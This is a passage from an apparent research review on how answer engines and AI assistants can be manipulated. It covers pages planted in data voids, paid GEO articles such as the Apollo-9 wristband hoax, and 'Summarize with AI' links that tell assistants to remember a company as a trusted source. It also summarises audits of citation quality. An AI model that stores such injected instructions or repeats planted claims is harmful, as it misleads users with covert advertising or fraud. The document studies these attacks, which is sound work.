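The tone of the question made little difference to how often the planted page appeared: in 34% of answers to excited questions, 31% of answers to neutral ones and 28% of answers to sceptical ones. These differences are small enough to be chance. The experiment can rule out a large effect of tone but not a modest one.

Using more of the planted page's vocabulary in a question raised the rate from 31% to 39%. A manipulator could therefore gain more by teaching people which words to search for than a cautious user can prevent by expressing doubt in the question.

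Of the 149 answers that cited the planted page or used its content, 40 (26.8%) included a warning or qualification. The researchers counted any nearby hedge, including a remark that the source was not official, so few of these may have been strong warnings. The other 109 answers, about 22% of all those collected, presented the invented content without any caution.

The tone of the question had more effect on whether the answer included a warning. Among answers that contained the planted material, 41% of those to sceptical questions included a warning, compared with 16% of those to neutral questions. The material also appeared slightly less often in answers to sceptical questions, so 15% of all answers to them contained the invention without a warning, compared with 25% for neutral questions. Guerra and colleagues write that scepticism helps "but weakly". On these figures, it prevents about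 two in five repetitions without a warning, which is worthwhile for a few extra words but leaves most of them in place.

### Page features in a regression and in the live test

Before writing their pages, Guerra and colleagues wanted to know which features of a page attract ChatGPT. They used 282 questions from BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, which comes with a list of relevant pages for each question. ChatGPT's web client sent the browser a record of the pages it had retrieved, so the researchers could compare retrieved pages with relevant ones that it had missed, and cited pages with uncited ones. In simplified form, their model was

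log-odds of retrieval (or citation) = β₀ + Σ β_f · X_f

where X_f is 1 if the page has feature f and 0 if it does not. The exponential of β_f gives the change in the odds that goes with that feature when the other 14 features are held constant.

Pages with accurate technical terms had 2.26 times the odds of retrieval and 1.71 times the odds of citation. For pages with statistics near the top, the odds were 2.11 and 1.17 times as high. An early summary made no difference to retrieval, but pages with one had 1.32 times the odds of citation. Pages with fluent prose had lower odds of both, although making prose smoother was one of the better rewriting methods in the 2023 benchmark.

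These associations may reflect differences between websites more than differences in writing, because the regression pools pages from different websites. When Chen and Koudas compared pages of the same website, the apparent advantage of a summary box fell from 20.9% to a statistically uncertain 6.9%. The questions also differ, and precise terms and numbers may help a page more in a search for an obscure fact than in a search for an internet provider.

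The live test gives a further reason for caution. The researchers gave 46 of their 56 pages five features that had looked beneficial in the regression, including technical terms, statistics and an early summary, and left all five out of the other ten. The pages with the features did no better than those without. With so few pages lacking them, a small benefit could have escaped notice, but a large one is unlikely. This result makes sense in a data void, where a page has no competitors to outdo.

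### Empty topics and crowded ones

Both studies indicate that a planted page can easily supply the answer on an invented topic, because a search for a term nobody else has used finds that page or nothing. Citing the page is in one sense correct, since it is the only source, but the engine errs by presenting a single unsupported page as if it settled the matter. Readers cannot detect this without opening the links and noticing that they all lead to the same place.

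There is less evidence that crowded topics resist invented claims. It comes mainly from the debate about junior programmers and from the keyboard, which had to compete with real products. In the programmer debate, Liu and colleagues obtained 16 answers that cited their material and three that contained a marker in the whole week. Guerra and colleagues included one void tied to a heavily reported criminal case, and its page appeared in one answer out of nine. Differences between individual voids accounted for 37% of the variation their model left unexplained. On the established domain, one page appeared in all nine answers, while the page about 5G towers appeared in none. Existing articles that rebut other rumours about 5G may have helped keep it out, but the researchers did not measure how much related material each topic had.

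Few people will ever ask about an invented fuel-tank concept, but ordinary commerce constantly creates voids. The name of a new antivirus product is a void on the day it appears, and so is the name a fraudulent shop invents. A shopper who sees that shop's name in an advertisement and asks an engine whether the company is trustworthy is in much the same position as the users in these experiments, because the company may have written every page the engine finds.

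### The ethics of publishing inventions

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, both groups accepted some risk of misleading real readers and tried to limit it. Liu and colleagues excluded medicine, finance, politics and public safety, deleted the posts they controlled, and reported their findings to the operators of all ten engines. Guerra and colleagues did not promote their pages and took them offline when the experiment ended.

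An earlier experiment, in which researchers published material about a fictitious illness called "bixonimania", shows why such care is needed. Chatbots then treated the illness as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Three researchers in India also cited the fake preprints as genuine sources in a medical journal paper that was later retracted, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on Nurse.org.

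The newer studies' safeguards also have gaps. Liu and colleagues state that their travel articles avoided safety and medical claims, but their own summaries of those articles mention pollution and toxic gas at real destinations. They could only ask others to delete the 13 posts that the vendor had placed. Guerra and colleagues' health topics included a hair tool that supposedly cures headaches. Their instructions for generating the pages ruled out any notice that the content was fictional, so readers would have had no warning. The harm was probably small because the pages drew little attention, but any members of the public who read them had not agreed to take part.

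The same restraint limits what the experiments can establish. Nobody could responsibly publish false evidence about vaccine safety to see whether ChatGPT repeats it, and Guerra and colleagues discarded ideas that overlapped with existing rumours of that kind. They did publish a page claiming that audits of election technology enable hidden vote manipulation, but they had not submitted its website to Google, and no engine used the page. The two studies' rates therefore cannot be applied to questions that thousands of pages already cover. Neither group measured whether people believed the answers.

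Researchers could still study crowding without misleading anyone about a real subject. They could invent a harmless topic, publish several pages that agree about it, and then add pages that contradict them, varying the number on each side. That would show how much existing material it takes to keep a false page out of the answer, which neither experiment measured.

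## Reported cases of manipulation outside the laboratory

The live experiments show that a researcher with a few web pages can get a made-up claim into an engine's answer. Evidence that people do this for gain comes instead from journalists, forum moderators, security companies and the police, and it varies in quality. A complete case would show that somebody planted misleading text to influence an answer engine, that a named engine repeated it, and that a person relied on the answer. Most published cases show only part of this.

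### An invented wristband on state television

On March 15, 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) aired a test of AI recommendations on its annual consumer rights programme. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reposted CCTV's account under the title *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告*. A GEO industry insider bought optimization software on a shopping platform and made up a fitness wristband called Apollo-9, with absurd features such as "quantum entanglement sensing". The software wrote more than ten promotional articles, with fictional customer comments and a top rating, and posted two of them through accounts the insider had prepared.

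Two hours later, the insider asked an AI model whether the Apollo-9 was any good. Using an article posted that morning as its source, the model repeated the invented features and recommended the wristband for older people and health enthusiasts. This was an ordinary data void, since nobody else had written about the product.

In the next, harder test, the software published 11 articles over three days: eight posing as expert reviews, two as industry rankings and one as a customer's review. The insider then asked for smart health wristband recommendations without naming a product, and two models ranked the Apollo-9 near the top. Liu and colleagues' invented keyboard also had to compete with real products, and only three of ten engines ever cited an article about it. The wristband is therefore a rare reported case of manipulation succeeding against real competitors.

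That success is hard to judge because CCTV does not name the models or say how many the insider asked, or how many times. The result would be alarming if the insider asked two models once each, but close to what Liu and colleagues found if the insider asked ten models repeatedly. The mix of article types probably helped. The insider said that varied articles let a model cross-check a claim, and in the SearchGEO experiments, false sources that seemed to agree independently worked much better than copies of one source.

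*Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports responses from two developers. Alibaba said that such techniques did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. That may be true, but it does not address the problem, because a planted article changes only what the model reads. ByteDance said that these systems did not affect its chatbot, Doubao. This is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' experiment a month later, in which Doubao often repeated invented details.

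Some users were still getting recommendations for the Apollo-9 wristband a day after the broadcast, according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026). Most chatbots later told users that the product was not real. The news coverage probably helped, because a search for the wristband would by then have returned reports about the hoax, a correction that a planted product does not get if it never appears on television.

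The story also changed as other outlets retold it. Cheng writes that two models recommended the wristband within hours of the articles' upload, which merges the two tests and shortens three days to hours. China Media Project (2026) describes this kind of manipulation as embedding hidden instructions, but CCTV describes ordinary-looking articles that contained false claims.

China Media Project gives the political background to CCTV's choice of subject. Four days before the programme, a senior political adviser warned in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, about "model poisoning" and "value infiltration". The Ministry of State Security had also warned about AI tools in December. China Media Project sees the broadcast as part of a coordinated campaign that also helps justify state control of information, though it accepts that the danger to consumers is real. This background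 doesn't make the demonstration false, but CCTV wanted a vivid example for a prime-time show and was unlikely to broadcast a failed one.

### What sellers promise, and the case of company earnings

The CCTV reporters also interviewed people who sell these services. One manager said that his firm had served more than 200 clients in a year and could place a client in the top three on any AI platform. He said the firm had to keep publishing because the models' algorithms changed every week. The operator of the wristband software, identified only as Li, said that merchants plant text themselves while hoping their rivals will not. He also said that some clients pay for text that damages a competitor. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's English-language channel, also reports on such "competitor-smearing" services.

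The prices are low for advertising. China Media Project, citing the Shanghai outlet Sixth Tone, reports that a three-month subscription costs 3,600 to 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765). Li said some websites now publish hundreds of paid articles a day for a few tens of yuan each. At that price, 11 articles like those about the wristband would cost a few hundred yuan.

In August 2026, the Chinese business news organisation Caixin reported that the practice had spread to financial markets. According to Caixin Global's AI-generated English summary of the report, the head of a leading GEO firm said that listed companies, their public relations firms and GEO vendors now meet before earnings announcements. The vendor first records how AI systems answer the questions that investors are likely to ask. It then writes material that supports the company's preferred account of its results and spreads it across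 the sites that the systems draw from. The service costs about 50,000 yuan ($7,200) a quarter. Companies use it to push down unfavourable coverage, and some use it to plant damaging material about competitors.

Vendors guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask an AI system about the company's earnings will see the tailored version. This figure is doubtful. A vendor can count how often its own test questions produce the desired answer, but it cannot see the answers that investors receive. The promise is also vague, because an engine that quotes the company's earnings release may already give the account the company prefers. In Liu and colleagues' test on the future of programming jobs, engines cited the planted articles in only about 5% of answers. A vendor might do better with a small company's quarterly results, which attract less discussion, but 80% would be a very large improvement.

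The summary is evidence that sellers offer the service and that at least one executive describes clients buying it, but it doesn't identify a listed company, an engine or any investor who lost money. Liu and colleagues showed with a $14 order that a paid vendor can change an answer about an invented subject, but nobody has published a comparable test for a real company's earnings.

Caixin also cites a finding by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that 250 malicious documents are enough to distort a model's output. The documents in that experiment were part of a model's training data, so the finding is weak evidence about earnings articles that an engine retrieves while answering a question.

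### The supplement forum that changed its rules

In June 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a long-running Reddit forum about supplements and longevity, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. According to 404 Media, they blamed companies that make and sell these products, often for uses that no regulator has approved. "Companies are using us for AEO," they wrote, meaning answer engine optimization, another name for GEO. Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026) reports that members can still discuss these subjects in weekly group threads.

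The moderators are well placed to notice planted posts because they see the same accounts and phrases week after week. It is harder for them to know the purpose of a post, since a company that wants to reach the forum's human readers would write much the same thing as one that wants to reach ChatGPT. Their announcement also mentions a surge of interest in peptides and a flood of AI-written material, either of which could have justified a stricter rule. The announcement is evidence that companies plant posts, but it does not show that the posts change the engines' answers, because moderators cannot see what the engines tell other people.

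Zhang and colleagues cite the episode as proof that attacks like theirs already happen "in the wild". Their source is 404 Media's article, so the two accounts amount to one report. Their supplement simulation estimates what such posts could do to one open-code agent, not what the peptide sellers achieved.

The new rule also stops members with real questions about side effects from starting threads, so engines will find fewer separate pages on the subject. Moderators can watch the collective threads more easily, but these threads may not protect the engines, since the comments Zhang and colleagues planted often worked even at the end of a long thread.

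### Instructions behind a button

Some companies try to influence the AI assistant itself instead of the pages it reads. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different texts with which 31 companies tried to make an assistant favour them in later conversations. The companies worked in fields such as finance, health, law and software, and one sold security products.

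The method relies on the "Summarize with AI" buttons that many websites now offer. Each button is a link that opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in. In the cases Microsoft collected, the request asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source. An assistant with a memory feature may store this as the user's own preference. It may then favour that company when the user asks for a recommendation weeks later.

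This is manipulation by hidden instruction, but it bypasses retrieval. It affects only the people who click the button, whereas a planted web page can affect anyone whose question leads an engine to it. The SearchGEO experiments, in which hidden instructions almost never worked, are a poor guide to how often the button succeeds, because they put the instructions inside web pages, where a model has some reason to discount them. The button puts the instruction in the box where the user normally types, so the model has little basis for telling the company's instruction from the user's.

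Microsoft's researchers could read the instruction in each link, so it is certain that the attempts were made, but not that they worked. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked or how often an assistant stored the instruction. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases its staff could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier in Copilot, its own assistant.

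Microsoft concludes that the technique is probably already widespread, noting that free tools let a website add such a button in minutes. Its count of 31 companies in two months is only weak evidence for this. The count excludes buttons whose links nobody sent by email, so the true number of companies is surely higher. But Microsoft handles an enormous amount of email, so 31 companies could also suggest that the practice is rare. Microsoft does not say how many links it examined in total, which would help settle the question. It also sells the security software that it advises customers to use to search for these links.

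All 31 were real businesses rather than criminals, and some may have regarded the button as normal marketing. A reader who hovers over the button can see the instruction in the link, and most assistants let users view and delete what has been stored. Few people are likely to check what was stored after asking for a summary of a blog post.

### People who relied on the answer

The cases so far have no identified victim. The closest to a complete case is an alleged fraud described in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). According to the FBI, an Oregon man used manipulated AI Overviews to convince women that he played in the National Football League. He and an accomplice allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of them. The Overviews would have been only one part of a longer deception, so the sum does not measure their effect.

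The case still matters because advice on fraud recommends looking up a new acquaintance's name. As with a newly invented shop, the person being checked may have written every page the engine finds. If the engine repeats those pages, the check gives the user a reason to trust that person.

Justin Elliott, a reporter at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, had a milder experience. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026), he recalls finishing a story and suddenly believing that he had missed something major. The cause was a loop between unreliable answers from Google and the fictional website of a real company. One clue was that the telephone numbers listed online for a multinational oil storage company also belonged to a baklava caterer in Houston, a taxi service near Dallas and a doctor's office. A professional investigator could follow that clue, but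 most people who want a quick answer would not call the number.

Whoever built the website may not have been aiming at AI answers, since a fictional company's site can also deceive people directly. A false answer alone is not evidence of manipulation. Google's AI Overviews once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, which Zhang and colleagues trace to an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. Nobody had planted the joke for an engine to find. By contrast, *Everything is not okay with DuckDuckGo and its AI* (Mirchandani, 2026) attributes a fabricated story in DuckDuckGo's AI assistant to coordinated misinformation. The two errors could look the same to a user, and only the history of the source pages distinguishes them.

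### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known political example is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has reported that chatbots frequently repeat the network's claims. Alyukov and colleagues reject the explanation that the network publishes so much that engines can hardly avoid it. According to Guerra and colleagues' summary of their work, chatbots referred to Kremlin-linked sites because of data voids, which are topics with little reliable coverage.

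The two explanations make different predictions. If volume is the cause, a claim should appear in more answers when the network publishes more pages about it, even if reliable outlets have covered it widely. If voids are the cause, the network's pages should appear mainly in answers about claims that reliable outlets have ignored, and one page might be enough to influence an answer.

The live experiments partly support the explanation based on voids, since one page was often enough on an empty topic and further articles brought diminishing returns. But these experiments did not involve politics or a network of many sites. The explanations are also partly compatible, because an operator who cannot predict which obscure claims people will ask about can fill more voids by publishing on thousands of claims in many languages.

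In a separate comparison, NewsGuard found that chatbots cited Russian disinformation when answering in Mandarin but not in English. Mistral, a French company's chatbot, answered one Mandarin question with the false claim that eight million Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, citing Xinhua, China's state news agency. Reliable reporting on such claims may be scarcer in Chinese, as the void explanation predicts. But Chinese and Russian state media also publish a great deal in Chinese, so the comparison does not separate the two causes.

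Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of questions. An auditor who starts from known false claims, as NewsGuard did in the Taiwan example, is likely to ask about subjects that reliable outlets have covered thinly. The results fairly estimate how engines respond to questions about those claims, but would exaggerate how often ordinary users encounter them. To decide between the explanations, a researcher could choose claims with similar numbers of network pages but different amounts of reliable coverage, and compare how often engines repeat them.

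If voids cause the problem, newspapers and fact-checkers can reduce it by writing about obscure claims early, and engines can warn users when an answer rests on few sources. If volume causes it, engines would do better to exclude the network's sites.

### Why cases cannot give a rate

The cases differ in which parts of the story they establish:

| Case | Evidence of planting | Engine that repeated it | Person who relied on it |
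|---|---|---|---|
| Wristband | CCTV's demonstration | Two unnamed models | None, since the insider asked the questions |
| Company earnings | A GEO executive's statement | None named | None named |
| Supplement forum | Moderators' judgment | Not established | Not established |
| Summary buttons | Links collected by Microsoft | Success rate unknown | Not established |
| Supposed football player | FBI allegation | Google's AI Overviews | Dozens of women, allegedly |
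| Oil storage company | Fictional website, purpose unclear | Google | One reporter, briefly |

Together they make it very likely that companies and fraudsters try to manipulate AI answers, and they identify several routes: paid articles, forum posts, false websites and instructions in links. They cannot show how common successful manipulation is. The number of reported cases depends on a chain of factors:

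reported cases = attempts × P(success) × P(discovery, given success) × P(report, given discovery)

Five reported cases, for example, could come from 10 attempts if half succeeded and journalists reported every success. They could also come from 10,000 attempts if 5% succeeded and journalists discovered and reported only one success in a hundred. Nobody knows the success, discovery and reporting rates well enough to choose between these explanations. Microsoft's figure counts attempts, so it makes no sense to add it to a list of successes.

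Detecting manipulation is probably the hardest part of stopping it. The wristband hoax was easy to expose because CCTV had arranged it and the wristband's features were ridiculous. A false claim that an ordinary antivirus program has won a laboratory test would not attract the same attention. People can miss planted text for years, even on a site with many volunteer editors. Zhang and colleagues mention a contributor to the Chinese Wikipedia whose hundreds of fake articles about Russian history escaped notice for more than a decade.

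Selection then works in the opposite direction, since the people who report cases favour striking ones. Lasso Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, tested a false claim that colloidal silver heals coeliac disease. Underhill (2026), in *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers*, highlights a success rate of 98%, which came from the most susceptible of five models, Llama 4 Maverick, and the most effective combination of techniques. With the same combination, GPT-4o mini promoted the claim in 84% of runs, while Grok and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently resisted it. The test is useful, and its finding that fake corroboration works best agrees with SearchGEO's, but the 98% figure alone gives a poor idea of the average risk.

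Repetition can inflate the numbers further. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in its public AI incident monitor, states that the technique involved more than 50 companies, but Microsoft had counted 50 texts from 31 companies. An AI system wrote the entry and apparently confused the two figures. An analyst who used the entry's figure would overstate the number of companies by at least 60%, and an answer engine that retrieves the entry could repeat the error and cite the OECD.

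## Audits of source diversity and answer reliability

Reported cases come to light because something went wrong, so they reveal little about how an engine normally behaves. An audit is better suited to that, because the researcher chooses the questions in advance, sends them to an engine and records every answer and link, whether or not anybody has tampered with the sources. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran such an audit in 243 countries and concluded that Google's AI Overviews have less varied content than its ordinary results, link less to little-visited websites and rely on less credible sources. Two other audits of Google contradict parts of these findings.

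### Three measurements of Google's answers

Aral and colleagues took real searches from nine public collections, dropped those not in English, and ran the same list in 2024 and 2025. They report 24,000 queries and 2.8 million results, but the list contains 11,372 different queries, and most of the results come from repeating them in many countries. In a dataset this large, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. They describe their three main differences as significant and plot the averages, but don't state the size of the differences in the text or supplement.

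To measure variety, the researchers converted each piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The pieces were the sentences or bullet points of an Overview and the short extracts on a results page. In simplified form,

variety = average of [1 − cos(v_j, v_k)] over all pairs of pieces j and k

where the cosine is close to 1 if two pieces mean nearly the same thing. If an Overview has three sentences and the cosines between them are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, its variety is the average of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, or 0.3. Overviews scored lower than results pages in every subject category. Since one model writes the whole Overview, its uniform style could have caused this. The researchers therefore had a program paraphrase both kinds of text for a quarter of the queries, and the gap grew.

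That check accounts for style but not relevance. Every sentence of a good answer addresses the question, whereas a results page usually includes some irrelevant extracts, which raise its score. Low variety is therefore weak evidence that an answer leaves out facts or viewpoints. According to The Decoder, Kirsten and colleagues looked at topics instead and found that even the most limited AI system covered 71% of the topics produced by all the search tools combined.

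Aral and colleagues used Cisco's list of the million most requested domains to measure how often Overviews linked to little-visited sites. They found that Overviews linked more often than ordinary results to the top 1,000 domains, and less often to the rest of the list and to sites outside it. A figure in the supplement points slightly the other way, with 23.3% of the Overviews' domains missing from the list, compared with 21.2% for ordinary results. The difference may arise because the main result averages over individual searches, but the paper does not discuss the discrepancy.

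### What a credibility rating leaves out

The finding on credibility depends on Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates more than 9,200 media sources. Failed fact checks make up 40% of its score for factual reporting, sourcing and transparency 25% each, and one-sidedness 10%. Its ratings covered only 18.7% of the domains in the Overviews and 20.8% of those in ordinary results. Most manufacturers, clinics and hobbyists have no rating, so the comparison leaves out most of the domains the engine uses. Aral and colleagues also merged the medium and low ratings, so an outlet with an uneven record counts the same as a conspiracy site.

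A rating for a whole domain also can't distinguish a careful article from a careless one. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) audits news citations using another scale, on which indiatimes.com counts as low quality. That domain hosts *The Times of India* along with much lighter material. A reputable outlet can still be wrong about a particular claim.

### Why other audits of Google disagree

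*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the sources of AI Overviews, Gemini and ordinary Google results for 11,500 queries. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) covers 55,393 trending searches run over 40 days in spring 2026, which produced 7,583 Overviews.

| Audit | Overviews' use of popular or dominant sites | Credibility of Overviews' sources |
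|---|---|---|
| Aral and colleagues | More links to the top 1,000 sites than in ordinary results | Lower |
| Grossman and colleagues | 36.5% of sources from the top 1,000 sites, against 37.8% | Slightly lower, on political questions |
| Xu and colleagues | 57.1% of links to the 100 most cited sites, against 71.1% | Higher (0.732 against 0.645 on a scale from 0 to 1) |

The disagreement about popular sites is sharpest for the first source on the page, where Grossman and colleagues found a top-1,000 site in 52.7% of ordinary results but only 40.0% of Overviews. They used a different popularity list from Aral and colleagues, which may explain part of the conflict. To compare credibility, they used the same ratings as Aral and colleagues and asked what individual members of Congress and losing candidates were known for. Sources with medium or low ratings made up 11.4% of sources in Overviews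 and 10.6% in ordinary results. Aral and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, but a gap of less than one percentage point would hardly matter to a reader.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the coarse rating categories used by Aral and colleagues may explain the latter's result. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Xu and colleagues' own scale is partly built from Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. Xu and colleagues' choice of comparison probably matters more. They counted about 41 links per results page, so their "first page" must include far more than the usual ten or so results. Platforms for user-generated content supplied 41.4% of these links but only 14.2% of the Overviews' links, and Facebook scores only 0.407 on the scale. The Overviews therefore look credible partly because much of the rest of the page is social media. In addition, about half of the searches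 were about sport.

Other comparisons support the finding that AI answers don't rely on social platforms more than ordinary search does. For questions about consumer electronics, Chen and colleagues classed 34% of Google's results as social, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's citations and 1% of Claude's. In a study reported by Fortune (2025), Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together supplied 15% of AI Overview citations and 17% of ordinary search links. Researchers have therefore not established a general decline in source quality, and their results depend on the questions they use and what they count as an ordinary result.

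Even when each answer is narrow, two people who ask the same question may read answers drawn from different pages. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same query twice from the same place and device, the sources overlapped by 66% for Overviews and 78% for ordinary results. Adding a question mark or writing "what's" instead of "what is" changed the Overviews further.

These audits all measure the engines' ordinary behaviour, and none shows that manipulation caused any narrowing of sources. Ranking systems, licensing and publishers' own choices could all produce it. However, if an engine draws many answers from a few pages, as Zhang and colleagues' research agents did with some forum threads, each of those pages becomes more valuable to a manipulator.

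### Which news outlets engines cite

Yang studied 366,087 citations from AI Search Arena, a website where people put a question to two AI systems and choose the better answer. News outlets received 9% of the citations. Reuters received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models and the Associated Press 12.2%. The top 20 outlets together received 67.3% of OpenAI's news citations, compared with 31.9% of Google's and 28.5% of Perplexity's. Between 90% and 96% of each company's cited news sources were classed as high quality, so an engine can concentrate its citations on a few outlets without relying on poor ones.

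Yang, who rated outlets by which voters share them on Twitter, also reports a "pronounced liberal bias". Between 15% and 26% of the cited sources leaned left and about 1% or fewer leaned right, but most were in the centre. Aral and colleagues found that Overviews cite fewer left-leaning sources than ordinary results do. The two findings are compatible because Yang did not compare the AI systems with ordinary search, where earlier audits had found a similar tilt to the left.

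An engine can also leave out an important outlet. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), an Icelandic audit, found that a deployed AI system never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in 287 answers based on web search. Publishers sometimes cause such gaps themselves. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC and Reuters, all of which block the crawler setting that governs Gemini's use of their pages.

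### Sources for answers about political parties

Two audits by overlapping teams examine which sources a manipulator could realistically publish on. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 4,200 answers about American and Japanese political parties, collected in September 2025. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki, Noguchi and Komatsu, 2026) analyzes 3,861 more, collected in May 2026 with new questions. Both sort cited pages by how hard it is to publish on them. The "low-barrier" group contains self-owned sites, such as personal blogs, as well as social platforms, so the share of user-generated content can't be higher than the figures below and is probably lower.

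In 2025, low-barrier sources supplied 30.9% of Gemini's citations on American parties and 19.9% on Japanese ones. OpenAI's share for Japan was 7.2%. The paper's introduction gives a general figure of about 30% for low-barrier sources, but the only share it reports that is that high is Gemini's for American parties. In 2026, Gemini's shares were 12.9% for American parties and 17.2% for Japanese ones, while GPT-5 cited almost no low-barrier sources in either country. The Gemini model and the questions both changed between the audits, so the drop doesn't reliably measure improvement, but it does show that figures for one engine can go out of date quickly.

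GPT-5 relied mainly on the parties' own websites, which supplied 67.2% of its citations on American parties and 83.1% on Japanese ones. A party's website is an appropriate source for its positions but a poor one for judging whether its policies work. On American parties, Claude cited mostly news organisations and companies. Telling the engines that the user was progressive, conservative or uninformed barely changed the kinds of source they cited.

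Mochizuki and colleagues conclude from the later audit that ruling parties are more exposed to manipulation. For questions about the Republicans, only 0.9% of Claude's and Gemini's citations led to the party's own website, compared with about 20% for the other American parties. But the Republicans were the only American ruling party tested, and three of the four other parties are small, so size could explain the result as well as power could. The 2025 audit supports the size explanation, since it found relatively few links to either major party's own site. The low share also may not mean greater exposure, because media and company pages made up most of the difference, and outsiders can't simply edit those.

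In data on Japan's 2026 election, *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026) found that press pages supplied 46.4% to 60.9% of citations on four engines, while independent institutions supplied only 1.4% to 3.0%. The press category combines independent reporting with paid coverage, so a campaign could get into part of it by paying.

### Three ways a linked answer can fail

The audits so far examine who published the cited pages. An answer can still mislead if the cited page doesn't support the claim, if the page supports the claim but is wrong, or if several links lead to pages that repeat the same original source.

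Suppose an antivirus maker falsely announces that its program blocks 99.8% of threats, a figure no laboratory has measured. A news site, a review blog and a forum post repeat the figure, and an answer engine states it with links to all three. An auditor who checks the links will find that every page supports the answer, even though all three took the number from the company's announcement.

Copied sources provide less evidence than independent ones. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4, and thinks a page is four times as likely to print it if it is true as if it is false. One page raises the odds to 4 to 4, or 50%. Three pages that checked independently would raise them to 64 to 4, or 94%. Three copies of one announcement leave the probability at 50%, though they look the same on screen as three independent checks.

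Real answers have failed in all these ways. Aral and colleagues describe a Google answer that said women who had abortions faced higher risks of infection and bleeding. The study it referred to had found those higher risks in women who decided against an abortion. Grossman and colleagues found an Overview that named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match that had not yet happened. It linked to several pages, which made the result look widely reported, but the claim appeared on only one of them, a Facebook post by a satirical sports account.

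### How often the cited pages lack support

Xu and colleagues broke 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each claim with the text of the cited pages. They classed 11.0% as unsupported. Of all the claims, 7.0% were not mentioned on any cited page, 2.7% were contradicted by a cited page, and 1.4% were ones on which the cited pages disagreed. Human reviewers checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

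The true rate could be lower. The researchers didn't collect the text of social media and video pages, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the answers that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed between when Google wrote the answer and when the researchers saved the page. But the true rate could also be higher, because a claim passed if any of the answer's cited pages supported it, even if the link beside the claim led to a different page.

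Because the average Overview contained about 13 claims, an error rate of 11% per claim left 58% of Overviews with at least one claim that their sources did not support. Audits that count claims are therefore hard to compare with audits that count answers. Aral and colleagues summarise a 2025 audit of medical answers, *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, in which even a leading system left about 30% of claims unsupported and nearly half of its responses without complete support. They also cite a 2025 test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, in which AI search engines cited the wrong news source 60% of the time. That test measured whether engines attributed news correctly, rather than whether sources supported their summaries. The lower rate in 2026 is not by itself evidence of progress, because the engines, questions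 and tests all differ.

Better sources would not fix this, because in Xu and colleagues' data, the credibility of an answer's sources was almost unrelated to the share of its claims they supported (a correlation of about 0.045). An engine can misreport a Reuters article or accurately repeat an unreliable blog.

None of these audits measures how often several links share an origin. That would require tracing each claim back through the pages that repeat it, which is slow even for one answer. The spread of machine-written pages, which can restate existing material in new words, may make the problem worse. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, Allaham and Diakopoulos ran an AI-text detector on 19,154 pages that engines had cited, and it labelled about 16% of them as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and a machine-written page can be accurate,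 so this figure is only weak evidence of copying.

Some answers include no references for readers to check. Aral and colleagues found that Overviews included references in only 50% of answers about Covid, compared with 92% of answers on other subjects. The Covid category was small, with 74 queries, but readers would have good reason to check answers on this subject.

### How readers respond to links

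These failures would do less harm if readers opened the links and discounted the bad ones. Aral and colleagues describe a large experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), in which Li and Aral found that adding links raised people's trust in AI answers even when the links were incorrect or invented. The increase was larger among people with less education and those who worked outside technology. A manipulator whose page is cited therefore gains some of this trust even if the page is unreliable.

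People also rely too much on wrong answers. Spatharioti and colleagues (2025) ran two randomized experiments comparing an AI search tool with conventional search. The AI tool halved the time people needed, and they were about as accurate as with conventional search when the tool's information was correct. When the tool made a mistake, many people followed it. They presumably saved some of that time by not comparing sources, which could have exposed the mistake.

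Users don't favor better-sourced answers either. Yang analysed 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user chose one over the other. Longer answers tended to win, but neither the quality nor the political leaning of the cited outlets had a detectable effect. The votes record preference rather than belief, and some users may have noticed a weak source and chosen the answer anyway. Still, a company that tuned its engine to such votes would push it toward longer answers but not toward better sources.

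## Tests of defences and the rules against manipulation

Users rarely penalise an answer for weak sources, so most protection against manipulation has to come from elsewhere. An engine can exclude certain websites, screen the text its searches return, check its answer before showing it, or warn the reader. Search companies and governments can also set rules for people who publish web pages.

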